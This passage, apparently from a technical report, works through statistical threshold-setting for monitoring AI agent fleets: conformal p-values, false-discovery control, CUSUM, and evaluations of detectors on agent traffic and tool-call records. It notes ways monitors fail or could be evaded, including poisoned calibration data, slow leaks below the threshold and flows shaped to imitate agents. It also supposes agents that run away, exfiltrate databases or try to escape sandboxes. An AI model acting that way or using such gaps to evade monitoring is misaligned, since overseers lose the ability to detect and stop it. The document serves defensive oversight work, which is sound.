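If the team assumes a γ of 0 when it is really 0.2, the 60 MB threshold produces 34 false alarms a day instead of 1.4. The formula gives a threshold for any q, however small, but a small error in γ matters more the further the threshold lies beyond the data.

Siffer and colleagues' streaming version, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 values and then updates the threshold as new ones arrive. A value above z_q raises an alarm and doesn't affect the fit. A value between t and z_q is added to the excesses, and SPOT refits the distribution. Any other value only increases n. With 1,000 starting values and t at the 98th percentile, the first fit uses just 20 excesses.

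They tested SPOT on labelled captures of real network traffic from two days in August 2012. The attacks were scans that send many SYN packets, which ask to open a connection. SPOT monitored the share of SYN packets in each 50-millisecond window, with q set at 1 in 10,000. When every flow in a flagged window was counted as flagged, SPOT caught 86% of malicious flows and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless ones.

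That 4% is up to 400 times q, partly because it counts flows while q applies to windows, and one flagged window can contain many harmless flows. Even if SPOT met its target exactly, it would raise 173 false alarms a day, because a day has about 1.7 million such windows.

SPOT also assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) criticises such tail methods for assuming little or no change over time. Siffer and colleagues offer a second version, DSPOT, which first subtracts a moving average. This handles a drifting average but not every kind of change. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, DSPOT's upper threshold stayed high after the large upward peaks had stopped, because the method still used all the earlier peaks to calculate it. Siffer and colleagues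 suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value shows how unusual a new score is compared with a calibration set, which consists of harmless sessions that the detector didn't learn from. If n is the size of this set, the p-value of a new session is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If the team raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at most α, the probability that a harmless session raises one is at most α. With 10,000 calibration sessions and α at 0.0004, a session raises an alarm if at most three calibration scores are as high as its own or higher. This rule is almost the same as the empirical quantile, but its false-alarm bound is proven for any detector and any distribution of scores.

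The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the sessions carries no information. A new harmless session is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its chance of being in the top four of 10,001 is 4 in 10,001. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that data collected over time often violate this condition.

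Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this gives little assurance to a company that has only one set. They propose corrected p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. Like the stricter quantile, the correction makes the detector less sensitive.

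With n calibration sessions, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a team with too few sessions can't raise any alarm at a strict α. Siffer and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to prefer extreme value theory. But conformal methods at least make the lack of data obvious, whereas a fitted tail gives a precise-looking threshold even when the fit is poor.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applies the conformal approach to AI agents. Its detector learns how one step usually follows another in successful runs, then scores each step by its prediction error. The threshold is a quantile of the scores from other successful runs. The paper claims a formal, distribution-free guarantee for steps that resemble those in successful runs. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, which is doubtful for steps in the same run because each depends on earlier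 ones.

Conformal calibration also can't make a detector accurate enough to meet a very strict limit on false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses it to detect attacks in industrial systems, where even one false alarm in six months can be too many. Meeting that limit would take a false-positive rate of about one in a million, roughly a thousandth of the lowest rate the paper's detector could achieve.

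### Controlling the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, so a 50% FDR sounds like a promise of 50% precision. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the p-values of all m sessions from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the target FDR.
3. Raise an alarm on the k sessions with the smallest p-values.

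Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, can fail under that dependence. If a team used it to test whether a day's traffic contained any incident, the chance of a false alarm could be 20.5% instead of the nominal 5% when the day had three times as many sessions as the calibration set.

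With the fleet's 200,000 daily sessions and a target of 50%, a session can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.5/200,000, or 0.0000025. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration sessions, so the team needs about 400,000 of them, or two days of traffic. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) derives the general rule that n should be about m/(αk), where m is the number of sessions tested, α is the target, and k is the number of incidents that stand out enough to detect.

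With only 10,000 calibration sessions, the procedure would raise no alarms unless at least 40 sessions in a day scored higher than every calibration session. About 20 harmless sessions would do so on an average day, so two incidents would rarely bring the total to 40, but an attack by 700 agents easily could. Unlike a fixed threshold, the procedure therefore becomes more sensitive when many sessions go wrong at once.

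Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a public dataset with 1,000 calibration points and a target of 20%. They report that 18% of the alarms were false and that the procedure caught 99% of anomalies. With the same settings, the fleet would get no alarms unless about 1,000 sessions a day scored higher than every calibration point.

The guarantee about precision is also weaker than it sounds, because the share of false alarms is counted as zero on days without alarms. Suppose a useless detector raises no alarms on half of all days and only false alarms on the rest. Its FDR is 50%, but its precision over the year is zero. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses a related weakness by bounding the share of false alarms in the actual results instead of on average.

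Waiting until the end of the day to sort p-values is too slow for stopping an agent, so online methods decide on each session as it arrives. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each alarm restores part of it. When anomalies are rare, the threshold falls towards zero during long periods without alarms, and the detector then finds nothing. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) describe this problem, known as α-death, in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*. Their method gives old decisions gradually less weight, so that the threshold never falls below a minimum.

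With a memory of about one day, a target of 50% and the method's smoothing constant set to 1, the fleet could have a minimum threshold of around 0.0000025, the same as for the first alarm in the daily procedure. This minimum avoids α-death but is still very strict. In one of Rebjock and colleagues' simulations, normal scores have a standard deviation of 1 and anomalies score 3 higher on average. A threshold of 0.0000025 would catch only about 6% of such anomalies, compared with 36% at the fleet's usual 0.0004.

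A team that knows its base rate can use a fixed threshold instead. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) gives a formula for this threshold, which comes to about 0.00001 for the fleet. But by the earlier precision formula, half of the alarms at this threshold will be real only if the detector catches every incident.

### Which sessions to compare

A baseline for each agent captures that agent's habits, but each agent in the fleet runs only 20 sessions a day. Four weeks of data give 560 sessions per agent, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0018. A p-value of 0.0004 would require about 125 days of data from an agent.

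A single baseline for the whole fleet has 2.8 million sessions after two weeks, but it can hide behaviour that is unusual only for a particular task. A coding session with 200 flows, five times the usual number for coding, might look ordinary in a baseline that includes web-application sessions. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) confirms that pooled p-values generally don't work well for cases that are unusual only in context. Pooling can also concentrate false alarms in one task type. If all 80 of the fleet's daily false alarms came from a task type with 10,000 sessions a day, that type's false-positive rate would be 0.8%, 20 times the fleet's average.

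Baselines by task type seem the best compromise for a fleet of this size. With 20 equally common types, each would have 140,000 sessions after two weeks, enough for a fairly accurate threshold at 0.0004. A team can still use an agent's history in the score, for example by dividing each upload by that agent's usual upload. It can then set each threshold using the scores of all agents doing that type of task.

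### Incidents hidden in the normal data

Some of the sessions a team believes are harmless may be incidents that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that this usually lowers the false-positive rate, because hidden incidents tend to have high scores and push the threshold up. The cost is a lower detection rate. They compared ways of cleaning the data on six image datasets, with a target false-positive rate of 1%:

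| Share of hidden outliers | False-positive rate without cleaning | After removing the highest scores unchecked | After checking the 50 highest scores | Increase in detection rate from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

The increases in the last column are relative to no cleaning. Removing the highest scores without checking them makes the threshold too low, because it also removes unusual but harmless sessions. Checking 50 sessions and removing only the real outliers avoided this problem. At 15 minutes per session, the check would take the fleet's analysts about 12 hours.

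Hidden incidents distort the threshold most when they are common relative to the target false-positive rate. Two weeks of the fleet's traffic contain about 28 bad sessions. At a target of 0.0004, about 1,120 calibration sessions score above the threshold, so 28 incidents hardly affect it. At 0.000007, only about 20 sessions score above it, and all of them could be incidents. A single large attack could distort even the looser threshold if, for example, 700 of the 1,120 sessions above it came from that attack.

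Bashari and colleagues' results depend on nobody trying to manipulate the calibration data. An attacker might raise the threshold before the real attack by making unusual but harmless-looking requests for several weeks.

### Sessions that are not independent

As with estimates of the base rate, sessions that share a model, prompt or tools provide less information than the same number of independent sessions. For equal-sized groups of b sessions, a standard approximation of the effective sample size is n/(1 + (b − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of sessions and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same group. With 280 sessions per agent and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 2.8 million sessions in two weeks of traffic are equivalent to about 97,000 independent ones. A team can estimate ρ by checking whether high scores cluster in particular agents. It can also test a threshold on agents and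 days that it left out of the calibration set.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that conformal methods still work for many kinds of dependent data, but with a weaker guarantee. How much weaker depends on the strength of the dependence, which a team would still have to measure.

Giving more weight to old sessions that resemble current traffic can correct for some changes over time, but it reduces the effective sample size. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) show in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* that this reduction can make the smallest possible p-value too large for any alarm. If only a tenth of 400,000 calibration sessions still resembled the fleet's traffic and the rest got no weight, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 50% would need 10 extreme sessions in a day, instead of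 one, to raise an alarm. They propose smoothing the scores to remove this limit, but the smoothed p-values no longer have an exact guarantee. Weighting also can't help with activity that never occurred in the old data, such as the use of a new tool.

### What normal data cannot show

None of these methods can estimate the detection rate, because that depends on the scores that incidents get. A detector that gave every session a random score would still have valid conformal p-values. At a threshold of 0.0004, it would raise the same 80 false alarms a day as the detector at point C, but it would catch one bad session about every three and a half years instead of 1.4 a day. To tell the two detectors apart, a team needs bad sessions, either real or staged.

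## Setting thresholds over time with methods from flood detection

A detector that scores a session only after it ends can't stop a runaway agent in time. Flood detectors also have to act quickly, because a flood of traffic can take a server down within minutes. They therefore monitor traffic continuously and apply the threshold to a running statistic instead of a single score, raising an alarm once enough evidence of a change has built up.

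### SYN floods

To open a connection under TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, a client sends the server a packet called a SYN. The server replies, reserves a place for the connection in a queue, and waits for the client to confirm. In a SYN flood, an attacker fills the queue with requests that carry false return addresses, so the confirmations never arrive. The server typically holds each half-open connection for up to 75 seconds, and once the queue is full, it drops every new request, including those from real users. *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and Shin, 2002) cites experiments in which 500 SYN packets a second overwhelmed an unprotected server and 14,000 a second disabled a specialised firewall.

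A SYN flood keeps the count of SYN packets high for minutes, so a detector can identify it with a running statistic. It can't rely on a single packet, because a forged SYN packet looks like a real one, or on a high count in one short interval, because real users also arrive in bursts.

### Measuring errors in time

When a detector runs on a stream, the two kinds of error are measured as waiting times. The mean time between false alarms replaces the false-positive rate. If a detector gives one verdict a minute with a false-positive rate of 0.0004 and the verdicts are independent, it raises a false alarm every 2,500 minutes on average, or about every 42 hours.

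Detection delay, the time from the start of an incident to its alarm, replaces the detection rate as the performance measure. Almost any detector will eventually raise an alarm if an incident continues long enough, so a detector should be judged by whether its alarm comes in time to prevent damage. A higher threshold lengthens both the detection delay and the time until a false alarm.

### Adaptive thresholds

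Traffic rises and falls with the time of day, so a fixed limit on SYN packets would be too low at noon or too high at night. An adaptive threshold follows the recent average instead. Siris and Papagalou (2004), in *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, describe a version that raises an alarm when

x(t) ≥ (1 + α) × m(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the number of SYN packets in interval t, and α is the tolerated increase over the running mean m. After each interval, the detector updates the mean:

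m(t) = βm(t − 1) + (1 − β)x(t)

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.98, the threshold is 1.5 times a mean that moves 2% of the way towards each new count. Siris and Papagalou required four counts in a row above the threshold to avoid alarms on short bursts.

Attack traffic also raises the running mean. If a flood raises traffic by 50%, the new level starts at the threshold, but the threshold then rises above it as the mean increases. The detector also records only whether each count crossed the threshold, so a count just above it has the same effect as one ten times higher.

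### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each count is above a reference value k:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

The method raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k lies between the mean count in normal traffic and the mean count during an incident. In normal traffic, most counts are below k, so the sum keeps returning to zero. During an incident, most counts are above k, so the sum rises.

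Suppose an agent normally opens about two connections a minute to hosts it hasn't contacted before, and a runaway agent opens about six. With k at 4 and h at 12, the sum might develop like this, with the agent running away from minute 5:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New connections | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

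The alarm comes in minute 10, although no single minute had more than eight connections.

Page introduced this method in 1954. *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods* (Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2012) summarises the theory. In the standard version, each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is after a change than before it. The sum measures the evidence for a change at its most likely starting time. Lorden proved in 1971 that, with the threshold h, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h observations. A team that wants at least γ observations between false alarms on average can therefore set h to ln γ.

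Lorden also showed that when false alarms are rare, no other method can have a much shorter worst-case average delay. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. When a team knows neither distribution, it can replace the log-likelihood ratio with any score that is negative on average in normal traffic and positive during an attack, but CUSUM is then no longer optimal.

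### A runaway agent

To apply Lorden's bound to the agent above, suppose its new connections follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a constant rate, with a mean of 2 a minute. A runaway agent has a mean of 6, so each minute adds 6 − 4 = 2 to the sum on average. The delay is therefore about 12/2 = 6 minutes with h at 12, and 6/2 = 3 minutes with h at 6. In practice, both delays are about a minute longer because the sum has to exceed h and usually overshoots it.

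S counts connections, not units of log-likelihood, so the bound needs a conversion factor r. This is the positive number for which the average of e^(r(x − k)) in normal traffic equals 1. For a Poisson count with a mean of 2, the average of e^(rx) is exp(2(e^r − 1)), so r has to satisfy

exp(2(e^r − 1) − 4r) = 1

The exponent must be zero, so e^r − 1 = 2r and r ≈ 1.256. The mean time to a false alarm is then at least e^(rh) minutes for each agent. A fleet of 10,000 agents running continuously has 14.4 million agent-minutes a day.

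| Threshold h | Delay | Mean time between false alarms per agent | False alarms a day across the fleet | Exact number for Poisson counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 minutes | At least 1,880 minutes | At most 7,700 | About 580 |
| 12 | 6 minutes | At least 3.5 million minutes | At most 4 | About 0.3 |

Doubling the threshold h doubles the delay but squares the bound on the time between false alarms. Going from one agent to 10,000 without raising the total number of false alarms therefore requires increasing h by only ln(10,000)/r, or about 7, which adds less than four minutes to the delay.

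A threshold on single minutes performs much worse. To keep false alarms to about 0.4 a day across the fleet, it would have to be set at 14 new connections in a minute. A runaway agent averaging 6 a minute reaches that number only about once every four and a half hours.

Other methods that use only these counts could hardly be faster than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites lower bounds on any detector's delay, which CUSUM approaches as false alarms become rarer. For the fleet with h at 12, the usual approximation to this minimum delay is about seven minutes. A team that needs a faster alarm has to collect better evidence, such as which hosts the agent contacted.

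### Where the base rate went

Like the Neyman–Pearson rule, the CUSUM calculation doesn't use the base rate. The team needs a model of harmless traffic, an idea of the shift it wants to detect, and a limit on the number of false alarms it will tolerate.

The share of alarms that are real depends on h and on the base rate of runaway agents. With h at 12 and one runaway agent in the fleet each day, about 76% of alarms are real. A team that has only Lorden's bound can conclude that at least 20% are. If one agent runs away each month, still with h at 12, the share is about 10%. With h at 6 and one runaway agent a day, it is 0.17%.

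Lowering h from 12 to 6 stops each runaway agent three minutes earlier, but it adds about 580 investigations a day, which cost $14,500 at $25 each. With one runaway agent a day, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if the agent would do more than $14,500 in damage in those three minutes.

### Results on recorded and simulated floods

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem of ordinary bursts by comparing how many connections open with how many close. A normal TCP connection opens with a SYN packet and usually closes with a FIN, or sometimes a reset. For each 20-second period, they subtracted closings from openings and divided by the average number of closings. When a site gets busier, both numbers rise and the difference stays close to zero, but during a flood only the openings increase.

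The method was tested by adding simulated 10-minute floods to traffic recorded at the University of North Carolina in 2000. For outgoing traffic, where a detector could catch a flood near its source, k was 0.2 and h was 0.6. The network had about 188 connection closings a second.

| Flood, in SYN packets a second | Share of floods detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 70% | 8 min 7 s |
| 35 | 100% | 5 min 45 s |
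| 40 | 100% | 3 min 4 s |
| 50 | 100% | 1 min 35 s |
| 100 | 100% | 20 s |

The reference value determines the weakest flood that the method can reliably detect. In theory, that flood's rate is 0.2 × 188, or about 38 packets a second, and in the simulation it was about 35. An attacker who needs 14,000 packets a second could therefore avoid reliable detection by spreading the flood over more than 400 networks of this size.

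Wang and colleagues report no false alarms on their recordings from three organisations. The recordings total less than four hours, so by the rule of three, this result is compatible with a false alarm about every 80 minutes. The true rate was probably much lower, since the sum stayed far below the threshold throughout.

Siris and Papagalou compared the adaptive threshold with CUSUM on two 11-hour days of the DARPA recordings, which averaged about 32 SYN packets per 10-second interval. They added about eight artificial floods, each about 10 minutes long, to each day. Both methods used α = 0.5 and β = 0.98, and CUSUM used h = 5 on a sum scaled by the traffic's variance.

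| | Adaptive threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Strong floods (250% above normal): detected | 100% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 0% | 0% |
| Delay | 30 s | 28 s |
| Weak floods (50% of normal traffic added): detected | 100% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 32% | Less than 9% |
| Delay | Not given | 103 s |

So CUSUM had a clear advantage against weak floods but little against strong ones. Eight floods a day is a lot, though, which keeps the share of false alarms low. If each flood raised one alarm, a 9% share means about 0.8 false alarms in 11 hours. If the same detector ran day and night and there were only one flood a month, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real one, and 98% of its alarms would be false.

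Their CUSUM also has a limited time to catch a weak flood, because k is 1.25 times the same running mean, which rises during the flood. A flood that adds 50% to traffic stops increasing the sum once the mean has risen by 20%, which takes about 25 intervals, or four minutes. *A Novel Approach to Detection of Intrusions in Computer Networks* (Tartakovsky, Rozovskii and colleagues, 2006) avoids some of this problem by updating the estimate of normal traffic when the sum has returned to zero.

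Settings from one network may not suit another. Siris and Papagalou varied h from 10 to 100 on traffic from the University of Crete, compared with 1 to 10 on the DARPA data. Their CUSUM also performed better on the Crete traffic than the version by Wang and colleagues. But they ran that version with a threshold of 9, while its designers had used 0.6 or 1, so the comparison may be unfair.

Tartakovsky and colleagues (2006) ran a separate CUSUM for each range of packet sizes, since a flood often consists of packets of similar size. In a simulated network of 100 nodes, the attacker's share of traffic grew from under 1% to 20% over 60 seconds. In the one run they describe in detail, the alarm came after 35 seconds. They also slowed down a SYN flood from the DARPA data until it was invisible on a plot. CUSUM detected it at least 200 seconds earlier than an adaptive threshold and another moving-average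 method at every false-alarm rate they tried, but the delays come from a single run.

In 2012, Tartakovsky and colleagues used a recording of a real SYN flood against a chat server at the University of Michigan. They counted connection attempts every 20 milliseconds. The counts averaged 1,669 in normal traffic and 1,888 during the attack. Besides CUSUM, they tested the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times instead of using only the largest. It has the shortest possible average delay when an attack comes after a long series of false alarms. Shiryaev–Roberts detected the flood after 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.21 seconds for CUSUM.

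Both methods raised many more false alarms than planned. The CUSUM threshold was 6.68, which by Lorden's bound would give an average of at least 796 samples between false alarms if normal traffic followed a Gaussian distribution. In simulations based on the traffic's actual distribution, the average was about 500. On the recording itself, there was about one false alarm every 143 samples. At that rate, a day of normal traffic would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

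A likely reason for the last drop is that the simulations drew each sample independently, while high counts in real traffic tend to follow one another. The mathematics is a less likely cause, since *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) found the standard approximations to be "reasonable" to "excellent" for a shift between two known values. A team should count false alarms on a continuous recording of its own traffic before relying on a calculated h. Tartakovsky and colleagues (2012) accepted the false alarms in exchange for speed and proposed a slower second check to remove them.

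### Which agent incidents these methods suit

CUSUM suits incidents that cause a sustained change in a measurable quantity. For example, a runaway loop raises the number of requests for as long as it lasts. An agent that copies out a database in many moderate uploads raises the number of bytes sent, even if no single upload is unusual.

CUSUM also works well when many agents change together, because a team can apply it to the fleet's total. Suppose 700 agents each open one extra connection a minute, which is a small change for any one agent. The fleet normally opens 20,000 connections a minute, with a standard deviation of about 141 if agents are independent, so 700 extra connections would stand out within a minute or two.

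Real totals vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. In the Michigan recording, the standard deviation was 2.8 times the Poisson value. If the same ratio held for the fleet, a CUSUM tuned to one false alarm a month would take roughly seven minutes to detect the change. The total would vary even more if agents started work at the same hour.

CUSUM doesn't help detect a single harmful request, such as a fraudulent payment. The request adds at most one connection to the count and does its damage at once, so there is no later evidence to add up. A detector for such requests has to judge each one separately.

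Bursts are a more common problem, because an agent's traffic depends on its task. With k at 4 and h at 12, any minute with 17 new connections triggers an alarm by itself. Cisco's research agent gathered information from 44 web sources. It would trigger an alarm if those sources were on different hosts and it opened them at an even pace in less than eight minutes. If each of the fleet's 10,000 agents did one such job a day, the fleet would have 10,000 false alarms a day instead of 0.3.

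Separate values of k and h for each type of task would help with this. It might be better to monitor a quantity that stays stable during harmless bursts, such as the difference between connection openings and closings used to detect SYN floods. For agents, this could be the number of connections minus the number that the tool-call record explains, but it would miss a harmful connection that came from an ordinary tool call.

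Slow leaks are hard to detect because they may never raise the average traffic above k. If an agent opens three new connections a minute instead of two, the sum still tends to fall. The same calculation as before gives r ≈ 0.55, so the average delay with h at 12 is at least e^(0.55 × 12) minutes, or about 12 hours. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that most analyses of a badly tuned CUSUM assume that the sum still rises after the change. It cites earlier work noting that if the sum doesn't rise, the delay can be longer than the time to a false alarm.

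A team can run a second CUSUM for slow leaks. With k at 2.5 and h at 35, it would detect the same leak in about 70 minutes, with the same bound on false alarms. But this works only if the normal rate is very stable. If normal activity rose from 2 to 2.5 connections a minute, the sum would no longer tend to return to zero, and harmless agents would keep raising alarms.

### Tests on AI agents

The known tests of CUSUM on agents use records of the agents' steps, not their network flows. A test on flows may exist, but for now the support for using CUSUM on agent traffic comes from the flood studies and these indirect tests.

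Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, examined whether a detector should measure time in seconds or in actions. He replayed 20 records of coding agents, varying the pause between actions. A CUSUM that added 1 for each error and subtracted 0.1 for each action gave the same alarms at every speed. A second detector, whose score decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds, alarmed almost continuously when actions were at most a second apart and never when they were a minute or more apart.

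This matters for the fleet example because it counts connections per minute. If a faster model doubled the normal rate from 2 to 4, k would equal the mean, and each agent would raise a false alarm about once an hour. Counting new hosts per action would avoid this if the agent's choices stayed the same. However, Modgil measured the pauses (median 1.53 seconds) in only five runs of a small model, and no detector in the study reproduced the moments when people would have intervened.

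*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a broader test, on 2,823 runs. Dubey's detector predicts each step of a run from the earlier ones and applies CUSUM to the prediction errors. He set the threshold from the highest CUSUM values in healthy runs, so his false-alarm limit applies to each run rather than to a period of time.

The detector caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset. Its advantage over a method that judges each step separately grew with the length of the failure. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after a failure began, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. In a benchmark from another team, 61% of failures ended within three steps, and the detector caught only 4.8% at a false-alarm limit of 5%. Dubey had deliberately introduced most of the failures in his own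 data, and they weren't attacks.

Thresholds set on one language model produced false alarms in 75% of healthy runs with another, and the detector ranked runs hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.53). Recalibrating on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. A company that replaces its agents' model should therefore expect to set k and h again.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) objects more generally that standard ways of setting CUSUM thresholds require a known or simple distribution of normal data, which it considers impractical for the text inputs and outputs of generative AI systems. The objection is weaker for counts of connections or bytes, which a team can measure on its own fleet, but it still applies whenever the agents' work changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) supports using change detection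 on deployed language models, and notes that an alarm may also mean that the old calibration is no longer valid. A CUSUM alarm on a fleet of agents can therefore correctly detect a change in traffic that was caused only by a new model or a new kind of task.

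## How detectors perform on the activity of AI agents

Few published tests measure how well detectors work on the network traffic of AI agents. Most tests use tool-call records instead, and in nearly all of them attacks are far more common than they would be in a live fleet. Their detection and false-positive rates are still useful, because a team can combine them with its own base rate of attacks.

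### Network flows

The best flow-level evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who recorded real agents and tested 13 traffic classifiers on 20 malicious and 189 harmless runs. All 13 classified more than 90% of the runs correctly, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious ones. The counts below are calculated from the published rates of seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 |
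|---|---|---|
| AWF | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | 6 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 |

AWF was right on 189 of the 209 runs, the same number as a program that never raised an alarm.

The five classifiers without false alarms classify each flow and then combine the results to classify the run. NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer do this by majority vote, which can work when most of a run's flows belong to the attack. A bad session in the example fleet has only four bad flows out of 40, so a majority vote would miss it even if the classifier recognised all four.

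Detection also depends on the kind of attack. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly every attack on a web application, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Four other classifiers, which read a whole run at once, did relatively well on all three kinds. Even attacks that look like ordinary coding therefore seem to leave some sign in encrypted traffic, perhaps because the agent keeps retrying.

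That conclusion depends on how the team divided its data. It split the runs at random within each task, so the training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks, only three of which were malicious. A classifier could have learned to recognise those three tasks without learning anything about misuse in general. Eight of the 13 classifiers come from website fingerprinting, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* cites earlier findings that laboratory results in that field may not hold when network conditions change.

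The classifiers often misidentified an agent's type of task. The best of the 13 chose the correct category, out of five, for 73% of runs. Across all 13, 35% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were misclassified as general question answering. A team that wants a separate baseline for each type of task should therefore take the type from its own assignment records rather than infer it from traffic.

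Other flow-level studies use simulated traffic. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) tested whether a router could verify that a flow came from an agent, and its classifier accepted 31 of 86 flows designed to imitate an agent's. An attacker who can shape traffic might hide among agents' flows, although the result partly reflects how the simulator generated the imitations. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, found that two common monitoring tools raised almost no alarms on synthetic agent traffic, but they also raised none on his simulated malware, so the test is weak evidence about either error rate. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, built a simulator to develop a way of storing agents' traffic as matrices that people can inspect.

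### Rare attacks in tool-call records

Abbasi and colleagues ran the most careful test on tool-call records, and first audited eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that included both normal samples and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. No evaluation varied that share, only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and six never tested a detector on data from a second source.

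To find out what such tests miss, they trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. It includes 5,536 hijacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary harmless ones and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look like attacks. The other 1,500 are attacks that failed. They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and left it unchanged for the test.

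They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, which needs no training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to check, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms each false-positive rate would produce in a day across the fleet's 200,000 sessions.

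| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are attacks | False alarms a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 38,400 |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 9,000 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 76% | 0 of 825 sessions | At least 77% | Up to about 800 |
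| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 44,200 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 62,600 |

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the regression raises about 12 false alarms for every true one at a 2% attack rate. At the fleet's base rate of 1 in 100,000, only one in 25,000 of its alarms would be real. The sequence model would do better, at about one in 6,600, but it would still raise almost 100 times as many alarms as the fleet's analysts can read.

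These thresholds were poor choices for rare attacks because they were set to reach a detection rate, not to limit false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer alarms, but the test has too few harmless sessions to show how many attacks it would catch at the fleet's usual false-positive rate of 0.0004. A single false alarm in the test's 825 harmless sessions is already a rate of 0.0012. Showing that the rate is below 0.0004 takes about 7,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and all of AgentDrift has only 5,500, including hard negatives.

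Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all harmless sessions are ordinary, 7.6% if 27% are hard negatives, as in the test, and 3.9% if all are hard negatives.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix matters as much as the attack rate. That seems too strong, since precision varies by a factor of three with the mix but by a factor of eight between attack rates of 1% and 10%. But a team can measure the mix without any real incidents. If only 1% of the fleet's sessions were hard negatives, the regression would flag about 770 of them a day, eight times the alarm budget, even if it raised no alarms on ordinary work.

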